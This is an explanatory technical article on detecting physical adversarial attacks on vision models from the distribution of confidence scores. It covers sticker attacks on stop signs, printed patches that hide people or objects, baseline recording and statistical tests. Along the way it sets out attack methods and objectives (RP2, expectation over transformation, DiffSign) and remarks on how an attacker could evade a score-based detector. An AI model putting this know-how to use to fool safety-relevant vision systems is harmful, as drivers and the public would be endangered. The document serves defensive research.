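# Detecting physical adversarial examples from the distribution of classifier confidence scores

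## Physical attacks on vision models and what a confidence score records

A physical adversarial example is a real object altered so that a vision model misreads or misses it on camera. The standard example is a stop sign with a few stickers on it, which a driver still reads as "stop" but a neural network classifies as a speed limit sign. Other examples include a 3D-printed toy and a printed board held in front of the body. During the attack, the attacker touches only the object, not the camera or the computer behind it.

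Two common types of vision model are the classifier, which gives an image one label, and the object detector, which draws a box around each object in a scene and labels it. Both attach a confidence score between 0 and 1 to the class they predict, and that score varies with lighting, distance and viewpoint. An attack detector, which is a procedure separate from the vision model, can collect an object's scores over many views and compare them with those of a normal object in the same conditions. An altered object may stand out in that comparison even if its label never changes.

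### From raw outputs to a confidence score

A classifier's last layer produces one raw number per class, a logit, which can be positive or negative and of any size. The softmax function turns the logits z₁ … zₙ into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / (exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + … + exp(zₙ))

A classifier with three classes might produce logits of 4 for "stop", 2 for "speed limit 45" and 1 for "yield". The exponentials are 54.6, 7.4 and 2.7, and dividing each by their sum, 64.7, gives probabilities of 0.844, 0.114 and 0.042. The model outputs "stop" with a confidence score of 0.844.

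Softmax guarantees only that the scores are positive and add up to 1, so a score of 0.844 doesn't necessarily mean there is an 84.4% chance that the sign is a stop sign. A photograph of a cow would also get three such scores, because the formula has no entry for "none of these". Doubling the logits to 8, 4 and 2 keeps the ranking the same but raises the top score to 0.980. Checking whether 0.84 means roughly 84% requires gathering many predictions with scores near 0.84 and counting how many are right. A model that passes this check at every score level is calibrated, but only for images like the ones in the check, which rarely include an attacker's stickers.

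Many object detectors output two kinds of score. Redmon and Farhadi (2016), in *YOLO9000*, introduced YOLOv2, an object detector that several well-known physical attacks target. For each candidate box it predicts an objectness score, which estimates how well the box overlaps with a real object of any kind. It also predicts class scores, each of which is the probability of a class on the assumption that the box does contain an object. The original YOLO model multiplied the two when it ran, using the formula in *You Only Look Once* (2015):

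score for class i = Pr(class i | object) × Pr(object) × overlap

In *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors*, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2018) ran YOLOv2 with a threshold of 0.1 on the product of a box's class score and objectness score. A box with a class score of 0.95 for "stop sign" and an objectness score of 0.08 would have a product of 0.076 and drop out of the output. A high class score is therefore no evidence that anything is there, and objectness is an estimate of overlap, not of the chance of being right. In *Robust Assessment of Real-World Adversarial Examples*, Jefferson and Ortiz Marrero (2019) filmed a vase behind printed patches and found that YOLOv2's confidence when it did report the vase was no clear guide to how well a patch hid it.

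Anyone who records "confidence" from an object detector therefore has to note which score it was. Some newer models have fewer scores to choose from. For example, Ultralytics, the developer of several YOLO versions, describes its updated YOLOv5u as "objectness-free". Figures for attacks on YOLOv2 may not apply to current models, since YOLOv2 dates from 2016 and the newest member of the family, YOLO27, from 2026 (Sapkota and Karkee, 2025, *Ultralytics YOLO Evolution*).

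### Stickers on a stop sign

In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017) introduced the altered stop sign that later work still builds on. They trained two sign classifiers. LISA-CNN covered 17 common US signs and classified 91% of its test images correctly. GTSRB-CNN covered German signs, with US stop signs replacing the German ones, and reached 95.7%. With full access to each classifier, their algorithm, Robust Physical Perturbations (RP2), computed patterns designed to make it classify a stop sign as a chosen speed limit sign. A mask confined the changes to the surface of the sign, and another term in the calculation favoured colours that a printer can reproduce.

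In the lab, the researchers photographed each sign from 15 positions, at different angles and distances between 5 and 40 feet. They counted an attack as successful only if the classifier had correctly read a clean sign from the same position. A full-size poster with faint changes made LISA-CNN output "Speed Limit 45" in all 15 positions, as did stickers that looked like abstract art. Stickers that looked like graffiti succeeded in 10 of 15. Abstract art stickers made for GTSRB-CNN caused it to output "Speed Limit 80" in 12 of 15.

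For the road test, the researchers drove towards the sign from about 250 feet away, at up to 20 mph, and classified every tenth video frame. The poster fooled LISA-CNN in 100% of those frames, and the art stickers fooled it in 84.8%. The art stickers made for GTSRB-CNN worked in 87.5%. These rates are somewhat high because the researchers cropped each sign out of the picture by hand. With semi-random crops, the art stickers produced the intended label in about 70% of cases on LISA-CNN and 60% on GTSRB-CNN, although the classifiers still got the sign wrong in 90% and 100% of cases, respectively.

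GTSRB-CNN gave the wrong label a score of 0.99 at 25, 30 and 40 feet. If 0.99 were the chance of being right, we would expect one error in a hundred such images, but all three were errors.

The technique still works fairly well. *Distilling Vision-Language Models for Robust Traffic Sign Perception in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) reports an experiment in which two printed RP2 bars covered about 19% of a real Speed Limit 35 sign. Four standard image classifiers, each tested at four distances up to 4.6 metres, read the sign correctly in 6 of 16 cases. The result is more worrying because the bars came from an attack on other models, but 16 cases is a small sample.

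### Why attackers optimise over many views

A pattern that an attacker computes for one photograph often stops working when the camera moves, the light changes or the sensor adds noise. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, dealt with this by building the changes into the calculation, a method they named expectation over transformation. The attacker first chooses a distribution T of transformations, e.g., rotations, changes of scale and brightness, and camera noise. For a solid object, each transformation is a fresh computer rendering from a new pose. The algorithm then draws a batch of transformations at random, applies them to the current pattern, and measures how probable the model makes the wrong label in each resulting view. It adjusts the pattern to raise the average, and repeats with new draws. In symbols, it looks for the altered pattern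 x′ that maximises

E over t from T of [ log P(y | t(x′)) − λ · d(t(x′), t(x)) ]

where y is the label the attacker wants, x is the original pattern, d measures the visible difference between the two, and λ sets how heavily that difference counts.

Athalye and colleagues 3D-printed a turtle with a texture from this procedure and took 100 photographs of it from many viewpoints. An ImageNet classifier labelled it "rifle" in 82, gave another wrong label in 16 and correctly labelled it a turtle in 2. The same model had classified an unaltered printed turtle correctly every time. The attack was less successful on a baseball with "espresso" as the target label, which the classifier labelled "espresso" in 59 photographs, something else wrong in 31 and a baseball in 10. RP2 averages in the same way, but over real photographs of the sign as well as simulated changes.

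Confidence scores might expose an attack because this objective has no term that makes them vary with distance or angle as a genuine object's would. It rewards a high average log-probability for the wrong label, so the classifier could give an attacked object the same label from every side and still produce an odd pattern of scores. This is an inference from the formula, and an attacker who knows about the attack detector could add the missing term.

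### Hiding an object and making it pass for another

The attacks on the stop sign and the turtle are misclassification attacks, in which the model outputs an object with a confidence score but the wrong label. A hiding attack makes the object detector output no detection.

Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé (2019), in *Fooling automated surveillance cameras*, designed an adversarial patch about 40 cm square that hides the person holding it. An adversarial patch is a printed pattern computed to change a model's output. They tested several patches on YOLOv2 by pasting them digitally onto photographs of pedestrians, at a setting where the model found every person in the unpatched images. The model still found 87.1% of the people with a patch of random noise, 77.6% with a patch that lowered only the class score for "person", and 26.5% with one that lowered only objectness. Lowering the class score tends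 to make the model assign the person to another class, and one patch whose objective included that score ended up looking like a teddy bear. Thys and colleagues also filmed people with the printed patch, and it seemed to work quite well, but they gave no count of frames.

The 2018 attack on YOLOv2 is a more useful source of counts from a real camera. Eykholt and colleagues put two printed strips on a real stop sign, and YOLOv2 missed the sign in 85.0% of video frames indoors and 63.5% outdoors. Faster R-CNN, an object detector that was not used to design the strips, missed the sign in 58.9% of frames indoors and 18.9% outdoors.

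Attacks that hide an object are a problem for any method that works from confidence scores, because a log of reported objects has no score for the hidden one. The attack detector has to read the boxes that score below the reporting threshold, or treat an object's sudden disappearance as evidence of an attack.

An attacker can also make a harmless surface pass for a sign, which researchers call an appearing attack. On production cars, this seems easier than hiding a real sign. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tried hiding attacks on four recent car models, and 28 of 30 combinations of attack, sign and car had no effect. The other two, one of which used RP2, hid a stop sign from the same car in every run. Three of the four cars kept a detected sign in memory until they had driven past it, even after the researchers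 had covered it for a minute. A hiding attack on such a car must work throughout the approach, whereas a false sign has to be detected only once.

Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) describe an appearing attack called DiffSign in *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*. DiffSign uses an image generator to make a picture that resembles street art or an advertisement, for example with a ghost in place of the word "STOP". They printed the pictures as 60 cm posters and filmed them outdoors from up to 30 metres away. Over all conditions, the object detector YOLOv5 reported the intended sign in 83.3% of frames. The false stop sign worked in 85.4% of frames in sunshine, 74.7% under cloud and 47.8% at night, while the false 5 km/h limit sign stayed above 96% in all three. On cars from two production brands, the attack succeeded in 97%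 of runs. Of 121 people who looked at pictures, only 21% took DiffSign's for a real sign.

DiffSign's loss function penalises a confidence score only while it is below the object detector's reporting threshold, so raising it above the threshold does not reduce the loss any more, whereas expectation over transformation keeps rewarding higher scores. The two methods could therefore produce quite different scores, but Ma and colleagues calculated success rates by counting frames, so those rates don't show whether the scores differ.

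### The same label with different scores

Two objects can get the same label in every frame while their scores follow different distributions. The RP2 lab test contains a small example. LISA-CNN read both the poster and the art-sticker sign as "Speed Limit 45" from all 15 positions, so nobody could tell the two apart from a list of labels. The scores that Eykholt and colleagues recorded look like this:

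| Score for "Speed Limit 45" | Poster, number of photographs | Art stickers, number of photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.50 | 0 | 4 |
| 0.50 to 0.64 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.65 to 0.79 | 3 | 9 |
| 0.80 and above | 10 | 0 |

The mean confidence scores are 0.81 and 0.62. The gap depends heavily on the camera's distance and angle. At 5 feet and 15 degrees, the scores were 0.86 and 0.39, but at 15 feet and straight ahead, they were 0.81 and 0.79. A comparison that ignores distance and angle could miss a difference, or show one only because the camera had moved.

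Both of these signs were attacked, and there was only one photograph per position. An attack detector would need to distinguish an attacked sign from a genuine Speed Limit 45 sign, which is a different and possibly harder comparison. Fog or darkness can also shift a clean sign's scores. This is an example of distribution shift, a difference between the data used to set a threshold and the data it is later applied to.

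### Detection rate, false-alarm rate and the ROC curve

An attack detector usually reduces its evidence to one number per case and flags the case if that number passes a threshold. This threshold is separate from the one the object detector uses to decide whether to report a box. The detection rate is the share of attacked cases flagged, and the false-alarm rate is the share of clean cases flagged. A looser threshold raises both rates, so neither means much without the other. Ma and colleagues found a similar trade-off when they tested existing defences against DiffSign. One defence, NutNet, cut the attack's success rate to 44%, but the model recognised only 4% of genuine signs while using it.

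A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the detection rate against the false-alarm rate at every threshold. The 30 scores in the table can illustrate this if we treat the poster as the attacked object, the art-sticker sign as the clean one, and higher scores as more suspicious. A threshold of 0.80 flags 10 of the 15 poster photographs and none of the sign photographs, for a detection rate of 67% and a false-alarm rate of 0%. At 0.70, the detection rate is 87% and the false-alarm rate is 33%. At 0.50, they are 100% and 73%.

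The area under this curve, the AUROC, summarizes it in one number. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen attacked case gets a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen clean one, with ties counting half. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. In the practice data, the score with the poster is more suspicious in 195 of the 225 possible pairs, which gives an AUROC of 0.87.

AUROC covers all thresholds, including impractical ones. An attack detector that judges each frame of a 30-frame-per-second video separately, with a false-alarm rate of 1%, would raise about 18 false alarms a minute on clean footage. For such a system, the detection rate at a very low false-alarm rate matters more than the AUROC.

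## Recording clean confidence scores across lighting and distance

An attack detector compares scores against a baseline distribution, which is a set of clean scores recorded under one environmental condition, i.e., one combination of lighting, distance, viewpoint, weather and camera settings. To record a baseline, a tester sets up the object, films a few hundred frames, runs the vision model on each and saves the label, score and bounding box. The tester also records the frames in which the model misses the object. Then the tester changes one part of the condition, such as the distance, and films again.

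### The vase experiment

Jefferson and Ortiz Marrero, at the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory in the US, recorded clean confidence scores from the object detector YOLOv2 for a green vase. They fixed a camera on a rail five inches in front of a sheet of Plexiglas and stood the vase 1, 5, 10, 15 or 20 inches behind the sheet. They lit the scene with either a halogen or an LED bulb, and stuck two-inch paper patches on the sheet, either in the centre or slightly to the right. The five distances, two bulbs and two patch positions gave 20 environmental conditions.

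Three of the patches were trained. ImageNet (O) lowers the objectness score, while ImageNet (CxO) and Composite (CxO) lower the product of the class score and objectness. Composite was trained on a larger set of pictures. The researchers also filmed the vase behind a plain white square of paper and with no patch at all. In each scene, they let the bulb warm up for 30 seconds, captured 500 frames and ran YOLOv2 on each one separately.

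With central placement, YOLOv2 detected the vase this many times:

| Bulb and distance | No patch | White paper | ImageNet (O) | ImageNet (CxO) | Composite (CxO) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halogen, 1 inch | 182 | 500 | 500 | 0 | 7 |
| Halogen, 5 inches | 404 | 500 | 500 | 0 | 20 |
| Halogen, 10 inches | 500 | 0 | 30 | 0 | 0 |
| Halogen, 15 inches | 298 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Halogen, 20 inches | 499 | 0 | 32 | 0 | 0 |
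| LED, 1 inch | 0 | 500 | 500 | 955 | 419 |
| LED, 5 inches | 500 | 500 | 500 | 391 | 500 |
| LED, 10 inches | 500 | 456 | 500 | 0 | 27 |
| LED, 15 inches | 500 | 0 | 500 | 0 | 0 |
| LED, 20 inches | 500 | 0 | 28 | 0 | 0 |

Even without an attack, the clean model missed the vase in 1,117 of 5,000 frames across the ten scenes. An attack detector that treated every missing vase as an attack would therefore have a false-alarm rate of 22% on this footage. The model found the vase in none of the 500 frames at 1 inch under the LED and in only 298 of 500 at 15 inches under the halogen bulb, although it found the vase in almost every frame at 10 and 20 inches under the same bulb.

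At 1 inch, covering part of the vase with white paper helped YOLOv2 detect it. Jefferson and Ortiz Marrero suggest that the model performs poorly on very large objects and that a patch gives it some context, but they didn't test this.

The 500 frames yielded 955 detections because, in nearly every frame, YOLOv2 drew one box around the upper part of the vase and another around the lower part. A baseline therefore needs a rule for which box's score to use. Bagley, Meakin and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters*, kept only the highest score in each frame, which seems a sensible default.

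YOLOv2 reported a box only if its objectness was above 0.5. The average score over the frames with a detection can therefore be high even if the model detects the object in only a third of all frames.

### Scoring a patch against the clean vase

To allow for the clean model's own failures, Jefferson and Ortiz Marrero defined a score for a patch P over a set of environmental conditions E:

S(P, E) = (1 / |E|) × Σ over e in E of [ f(no patch, e) − f(P, e) ] / n

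Here f is the number of detections in condition e, and n is the number of frames (500). If the clean model always finds the object and the patch always hides it, the score is 1. Because YOLOv2 missed the object in 22% of the clean frames, a perfect patch in this experiment would have scored about 0.78.

Composite (CxO) scored 0.536 and ImageNet (CxO) scored 0.424. A blank piece of white paper came third with 0.241, ahead of ImageNet (O), a patch trained to hide the vase, which scored 0.135.

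This score can obscure a patch's large effect at one distance. For ImageNet (O) in the centre under the LED, the differences from the clean counts at the five distances are −500, 0, 0, 0 and 472. They add up to −28, and dividing by 5 × 500 gives a score of about −0.011. The score is near zero even though the patch hid the vase in 472 of 500 frames at 20 inches, because the −500 at 1 inch, where the clean model found nothing, cancels this out.

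The three zeros are also a problem because they show only that YOLOv2 found the vase in every frame at 5, 10 and 15 inches, with and without the patch. The 500 confidence scores behind each count could still be very different, so Jefferson and Ortiz Marrero went on to compare whole distributions of scores.

Double boxes also distort S(P, E). If we count the 955 detections as 500, the score for ImageNet (CxO) rises from 0.424 to 0.469.

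A larger problem is that the patch stayed on the sheet while the vase moved back, so it blocked more of the vase at longer distances. At 20 inches, YOLOv2 missed the vase in over 97% of the frames with a patch. Jefferson and Ortiz Marrero think this may be simply because the patches blocked the vase. Without the 20-inch scenes, the scores would be 0.420 for Composite (CxO), 0.280 for ImageNet (CxO), 0.066 for white paper and −0.074 for ImageNet (O). The overall score for ImageNet (O) is therefore positive only because of the 20-inch scenes, where white paper worked nearly as well.

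### Blank patches as controls

White paper covers the same area as an adversarial patch but has no computed pattern, so it shows how much of the effect comes from covering the object. Composite (CxO) had an effect 0.295 larger than white paper's, and this difference is a better estimate of the pattern's effect than the full 0.536.

Bagley and colleagues placed a screen in front of life-sized cardboard cut-outs of six celebrities and displayed one patch after another on it, which kept the patches' position, angle and size the same. As controls, they used a black screen and a patch of random noise. With either control, the scores for the cut-outs tended to fall as the camera moved from 2 to 9 metres away. The trained patches also tended to lose their effect with distance, though with large, irregular spikes. A screen gives off its own light, so a black one is not quite equivalent to blank paper.

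Researchers can also record controls on the road. In *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* (2025), a car started 20 metres from a pedestrian with an A4 sheet on their chest and drove towards them. The object detector found the pedestrian with confidence above 0.9 when the sheet was blank, but failed to find them when the sheet carried an adversarial patch.

Another reason to record blank patches is that real signs pick up mud, snow and ordinary stickers, none of which is an attack. If all the clean recordings show spotless objects, the attack detector may flag anything partly covered. Recordings with patches of white paper or random noise would at least show how often that happens.

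### Choosing the distances, angles and placements

Jefferson and Ortiz Marrero used analysis of variance, which divides the variation in results among its possible causes. Distance accounted for about 46% of the variation in their scores, the choice of patch for 10% and the bulb for 6%. This suggests varying distance first, although some of its effect comes from the patch blocking the view.

Placement made no significant difference, but the researchers filmed the clean vase only in the centre. When the patch was on the right, the vase stood left of centre. Half of each patch's score therefore lacks a matching clean baseline, which weakens the result. Clean and patched recordings should match in placement as well as in distance and light.

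Shams, Nassi and colleagues (2025), in *A Privacy Enhancing Technique to Evade Detection by Street Video Cameras*, recorded clean scores on a much finer grid. They filmed a person without a patch for one minute at each of three distances and eight angles, with the camera at three heights, in a lab, in the morning, in the afternoon and at night. With YOLOv3 in the lab and the camera 0.6 metres up, the mean score for the person side-on was 0.34 at 10 metres and 0.86 at 5 metres, but 0.0 at 2.5 metres. The score was lowest at the closest position, as with the vase under the LED. Extrapolating from the scores at 5 and 10 metres would have predicted a very high score at 2.5 metres.

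Shams and colleagues also found that the conditions that lower confidence differ between models. Faster R-CNN's mean scores stayed between 0.99 and 1.0 in daylight but fell as low as 0.55 at night. YOLOv3 sometimes scored higher at night. With the camera at 1.8 metres and the person 10 metres away at an angle of 0°, its mean score was 0.63 in the morning and 0.94 at night. A baseline recorded for one model is therefore a poor substitute for a baseline recorded for another.

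These figures are averages over the "person" boxes that each model output, so they don't show how widely the scores spread or how many frames had no box, both of which an attack detector would need.

For a fixed camera, everyday footage can supply part of the baseline. Shams and colleagues took four-hour recordings of three public places, ran one frame every two seconds through the models, and mapped the mean confidence score for a person at each point in the image. At Shibuya Crossing in Tokyo, Faster R-CNN's scores were low far from the camera and close to it, where a pole partly hid people. Collecting this footage takes little effort, but it mixes thousands of different people, and nobody has checked that they were all unaltered.

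Attack studies often record much less. *Budget-Aware Adaptive Adversarial Patches for Black-Box Object Detection* (2026) gives YOLOv5's clean score for a bottle only as above 0.90. In one of the paper's four shots with a printed patch, the model still labelled a different bottle correctly with a score of 0.81, although it drew the box in the wrong place. It's hard to know whether 0.81 is low without a set of clean scores for that bottle at the same distance (54 cm).

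*Towards an End-to-End (E2E) Adversarial Learning and Application in the Physical World* (2025) lists clean YOLOv3 scores for five objects at half a metre. The potted plant scored 0.81 without a patch and 0.87 with a printed one. The patch may have raised the score, or the difference may be ordinary variation. One score per condition is not enough to tell which.

### Fixed or automatic exposure

In their slides, Jefferson and Ortiz Marrero list focusing and automatic exposure among the difficulties of real-world testing. A camera that keeps adjusting its settings produces different pictures of an unchanged object.

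Paul, Rao and colleagues (2022), in *Why is the video analytics accuracy fluctuating*, pointed cameras at motionless models of people and cars and counted the objects YOLOv5 found in each frame. With compressed video under a fluorescent light, the count changed between consecutive frames by as much as 17.4% of the true number of objects. The largest change fell to 13.0% without compression, and to 8.7% when they also used a light that didn't flicker.

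Paul and colleagues attribute much of the remaining fluctuation to the camera changing its exposure time and gain (how much it amplifies the signal). When they lowered the camera's maximum exposure time from 1/4 to 1/120 of a second, the largest change fell from 13.0% to 8.7%. The largest change also differed between camera models, at 13.1% on one and 4.4% on another. These figures measure changes in object counts, not scores, but a count usually changes because a score has crossed the reporting threshold, so the scores were probably changing too.

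Similar instability occurs in ordinary footage. *Why Accuracy Is Not Enough* (Thiruvathukal, 2022) reports that the consistency of object detectors across video frames ranges from 83.2% to 97.1%, depending on the dataset.

Testers can fix the exposure by hand, or keep it automatic and record more shots. In *Unexplored Faces of Robustness and Out-of-Distribution*, Baek, Park and colleagues (2024) took five automatic shots of each picture under each light because the camera could choose different settings every time.

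Fixing the exposure makes the experiment easier to control, but if the deployed camera adjusts its exposure automatically, the baseline won't match how it behaves in use. In that case, the baseline should include those adjustments, and the tester should save the exposure settings with every frame.

Choosing camera settings to maximize the classifier's confidence would be risky in an attack detector, because it changes the distribution of scores that the detector checks. It can still help ordinary classification. Automatic exposure is designed to produce pictures that look good to people, but *Adaptive Camera Sensor for Vision Models* (Baek, Han and colleagues, 2025) found that the best settings vary with the model and the scene. The paper's method, Lens, picks the settings that give the highest confidence score, and it improved accuracy in the paper's tests.

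Lens's advantage also seems to depend on how the pictures were taken. In *Separating Environment and Sensor Shift from Acquisition Protocol in Physical Vision Benchmarks*, Yuan, Khodabandehlou and colleagues (2026) photographed 20 of the same source images in four new set-ups, and Lens did slightly worse on average than automatic exposure in all four.

Their other finding matters more for a baseline. Average accuracy with automatic exposure ranged from 54% to 88% across the four set-ups, although they used the same source images, light levels and manual exposure settings and differed only in print size and zoom. These figures are for accuracy, not confidence, and come from only 20 images, but "50% light, automatic exposure" clearly does not fully describe an environmental condition. Yuan and colleagues call for explicit reporting of how the pictures were taken.

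They also suspect that some older pictures came out dark because the camera set its exposure for a large white page instead of the small print in the middle. A big white patch might likewise make an automatic camera darken the whole picture, and so lower an object's score without covering anything important.

### Patches under changing light

In *Breaking the Illusion*, Schack, Petrovic and Saukh (2024) studied light more closely than the vase experiment, which had only two bulbs. They filmed a still indoor scene with a fixed exposure time and varied the light from 4 to 61 lux (the unit for light falling on a surface), which is fairly dim. An older dataset, from *Active Control of Camera Parameters for Object Detection Algorithms* (2017), covers five kinds of object at 50 to 3,200 lux.

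For each object, Schack and colleagues recorded YOLOv5's confidence under normal lighting, with and without a printed patch overlapping it. The patch was 11 cm square for the tennis racket and 7 cm for everything else.

| Object | Clean mean | Clean standard deviation | Patched mean | Patched standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tennis racket | 0.915 | 0.003 | 0.134 | 0.162 |
| Potted plant | 0.814 | 0.028 | 0.514 | 0.070 |
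| Cup | 0.781 | 0.066 | 0 | 0 |
| Spoon | 0.768 | 0.013 | 0.162 | 0.145 |
| Picture of a person | 0.704 | 0.029 | 0.192 | 0.168 |
| Bottle | 0.670 | 0.072 | 0 | 0 |
| Vase | 0.141 | 0.176 | 0 | 0 |

The patch changed the spread of the confidence scores as well as their mean. The standard deviation for the person rose from 0.029 to 0.168, probably because the model detected the picture in some frames and not in others. An attack detector could use the wider spread as evidence even where the mean drops only slightly.

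Schack and colleagues left the vase out of their later tests because its clean score was so low and unsteady. That is reasonable for a study of patches, but an attack detector also has to handle objects that the model barely recognises. For these objects, a sudden failure to recognise one is weak evidence of an attack.

Brighter light made the patch more effective on a person but less effective on a tennis racket. The patched person's score fell from 0.625 at 4 lux to 0.009 at 61 lux, while the patched racket's rose from 0 at 6 lux to 0.75 at 45 lux. Schack and colleagues have no firm explanation for the difference. It's also unclear how much of the change comes from the light itself, because the clean scores they list are for normal lighting, and a clean recording at every light level would be enough to find out.

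To check that a patch wasn't merely covering the object, they repeated the patch-size tests with a control patch of random noise. They counted a result only if the object's confidence score was at least 0.3 higher with the control than with the adversarial patch.

Simulated lighting is, for now, a doubtful replacement for real recordings, although filming an object once and creating the other lighting conditions on a computer would save a lot of work. Schack and colleagues compared real and simulated coloured light using YOLOv3 and a second patch, designed to suppress detections anywhere in a scene. Mean average precision, which summarises how well a model finds and labels all the objects in a picture, was 0.40 under a real coloured lamp and 0.14 under their best digital imitation of the same light. They had fitted the imitation on just 23 images, so a better one might come closer.

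### Frames and set-ups

Five hundred frames of a still scene are not independent measurements. They show how much camera noise changes the score, but little about how the score would change if someone picked up the vase and put it back half an inch to the left. The tennis racket's clean scores had a standard deviation of 0.003. If a tester set a threshold from that spread alone, a harmless shift of 0.02 in the score would be almost seven standard deviations from normal and would look like an attack.

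Jefferson and Ortiz Marrero recorded one clean run for each distance and bulb, so the dip to 298 detections at 15 inches could come from one unlucky position. They also filmed in a fixed order of no patch, white paper, then the trained patches, so any slow drift in the lamp or background would coincide with the change of patch. Such drift is plausible because a vent in their laboratory sometimes moved the background. Conditions are even harder to control outdoors. The driving test with the blank A4 sheet used the same car, camera and pedestrian throughout, but the researchers acknowledge that weather, light and exact positions could have differed between the clean and patched runs.

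A better plan is to remove the object and put it back several times, film fewer frames on each occasion, and shuffle the order of clean and patched recordings. The tester can then compare clean recordings from different occasions to see how much the scores differ without an attack.

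## Comparing two distributions of confidence scores

To compare a suspect object with its baseline distribution, an attack detector needs a number for how much two sets of confidence scores differ. The difference between the averages is the simplest choice, but it can miss a real change. Suppose a classifier labels a clean sign "stop" in five frames and a suspect sign "stop" in five more, with these scores:

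- clean sign: 0.91, 0.92, 0.93, 0.94, 0.95
- suspect sign: 0.87, 0.90, 0.93, 0.96, 0.99

Both signs get the same label and the same mean score of 0.93, but the suspect sign's scores have three times the standard deviation.

### The Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic

The Kolmogorov-Smirnov (KS) statistic is the largest vertical gap between two cumulative distributions. If F(s) is the share of clean scores at or below s, and G(s) is the same share for the suspect scores, then

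D = max over s of | F(s) − G(s) |

The shares change only at scores that occur in one of the sets, so it's enough to check those:

| Score s | Clean share, F(s) | Suspect share, G(s) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.87 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 0.90 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 0.91 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| 0.92 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 |
| 0.93 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 |
| 0.94 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| 0.95 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| 0.96 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
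| 0.99 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The largest gap is 0.4, so D = 0.4. For an attack detector that judges single frames, this is the largest difference between detection rate and false-alarm rate that any single cut-off can give on these ten scores. Flagging every score of 0.90 or below gives this difference, with a detection rate of 40% and a false-alarm rate of 0%.

A two-sample test measures how likely a gap this large is to arise by chance. If both signs had the same distribution of scores and all the frames were independent, every way of interleaving five clean and five suspect scores would be equally likely. Of the 252 ways, 220 give a gap of 0.4 or more, so the p-value, the probability of a gap at least this large under these assumptions, is 220/252, or 0.87. These ten frames give no evidence of an attack.

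For two sets of n scores each and a gap of D = k/n, there is an exact formula, which Wei and Dudley (2011), in *Dvoretzky-Kiefer-Wolfowitz Inequalities for the Two-sample Case*, credit to Gnedenko and Korolyuk:

p = 2 × [ C(2n, n + k) − C(2n, n + 2k) + C(2n, n + 3k) − … ] / C(2n, n)

Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a, and the sum stops when n + ik exceeds 2n. With five scores per set, only complete separation (D = 1) gives a p-value below 0.05.

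### The Wasserstein distance

The Wasserstein distance is the smallest average distance that scores must move to turn one distribution into the other. For two sets of equal size, we can find it by sorting both sets and pairing their scores in order, lowest with lowest. The distances between the paired scores for the two signs are 0.04, 0.02, 0, 0.02 and 0.04, which add up to 0.12, so the average is 0.024.

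For sets of any size, the formula uses quantile functions. F⁻¹(u) is the score below which a share u of the clean scores lies, and G⁻¹(u) is the same for the suspect scores:

W = ∫ from 0 to 1 of | F⁻¹(u) − G⁻¹(u) | du

Ramdas, García Trillos and Cuturi (2015), in *On Wasserstein Two Sample Testing and Related Families of Nonparametric Tests*, describe the Wasserstein distance (W) as measuring "horizontal" discrepancies, whereas the KS statistic (D) measures a vertical one. D is the largest vertical gap between the two cumulative curves, and W is the area between them. A tester with 500 clean scores and 298 suspect ones can estimate W by comparing quantiles, such as every percentile. *Data-Space Validation of High-Dimensional Models by Comparing Sample Quantiles* (2024) recommends checking that there are enough quantiles for a reliable estimate.

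Nwaigwe, Carboni and colleagues used the Wasserstein distance to detect attacks, but not on confidence scores, in *Graph-based methods coupled with specific distributional distances for adversarial attack detection* (2023). They traced which connections inside a neural network contributed most to its output for an image, and counted these connections at each neuron. They then measured how far the counts were from those of normal images and those of attacked images, and treated an image as suspicious if its counts were relatively far from the normal ones. Their method handles digital images one at a time and needs examples of attacks, whereas a baseline of confidence scores needs only clean recordings.

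### Shifts, wider spreads and outliers

KS and the Wasserstein distance can disagree about which of two suspect objects is further from the baseline. The table compares three suspect sets with the clean scores from 0.91 to 0.95:

| Suspect scores | Mean | KS | Wasserstein |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.87, 0.90, 0.93, 0.96, 0.99 | 0.93 | 0.4 | 0.024 |
| 0.47, 0.90, 0.93, 0.96, 0.99 | 0.85 | 0.4 | 0.104 |
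| 0.86, 0.87, 0.88, 0.89, 0.90 | 0.88 | 1 | 0.050 |

Lowering one score from 0.87 to 0.47 more than quadruples the Wasserstein distance but leaves KS unchanged, because KS depends only on the order of the scores. In the bottom row, every suspect score is slightly below every clean one, so KS takes its maximum value of 1 even though no score had to move more than 0.05. KS is therefore better at detecting a small, consistent shift when the scores are steady, and the Wasserstein distance is better at detecting a few frames in which confidence collapses.

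KS is also weak at detecting a wider spread around the same centre, which matters because printed patches often make scores less steady. *Kolmogorov Smirnov Two Sample*, from the US standards agency NIST, gives an example comparing 62 random numbers with a standard deviation of 1.95 to 45 with a standard deviation of 0.70. The KS statistic is 0.244, below the 0.266 needed for significance at the 5% level, even though the first set is almost three times as spread out.

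*Testing for differences between two distributions in the presence of serial correlation* (Lanzante, 2021) explains that KS is most sensitive near the middle of a distribution. The related Kuiper's test adds the largest gap in one direction to the largest gap in the other. A wider spread produces both gaps because it puts extra scores at the bottom and top. For the stop signs with equal means, Kuiper's statistic is 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.8. Kuiper's test seems a sensible addition to an attack detector, though its critical values are higher than those of KS.

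Tests designed for one kind of change can do even better. Hodges (1958) notes in *The significance probability of the Smirnov two-sample test* that the KS test is not very powerful against a simple shift, a tradeoff for being able to detect any difference given enough data. A comparison of means would probably need fewer frames if attacks always lowered the score, but a tester can't assume that they do.

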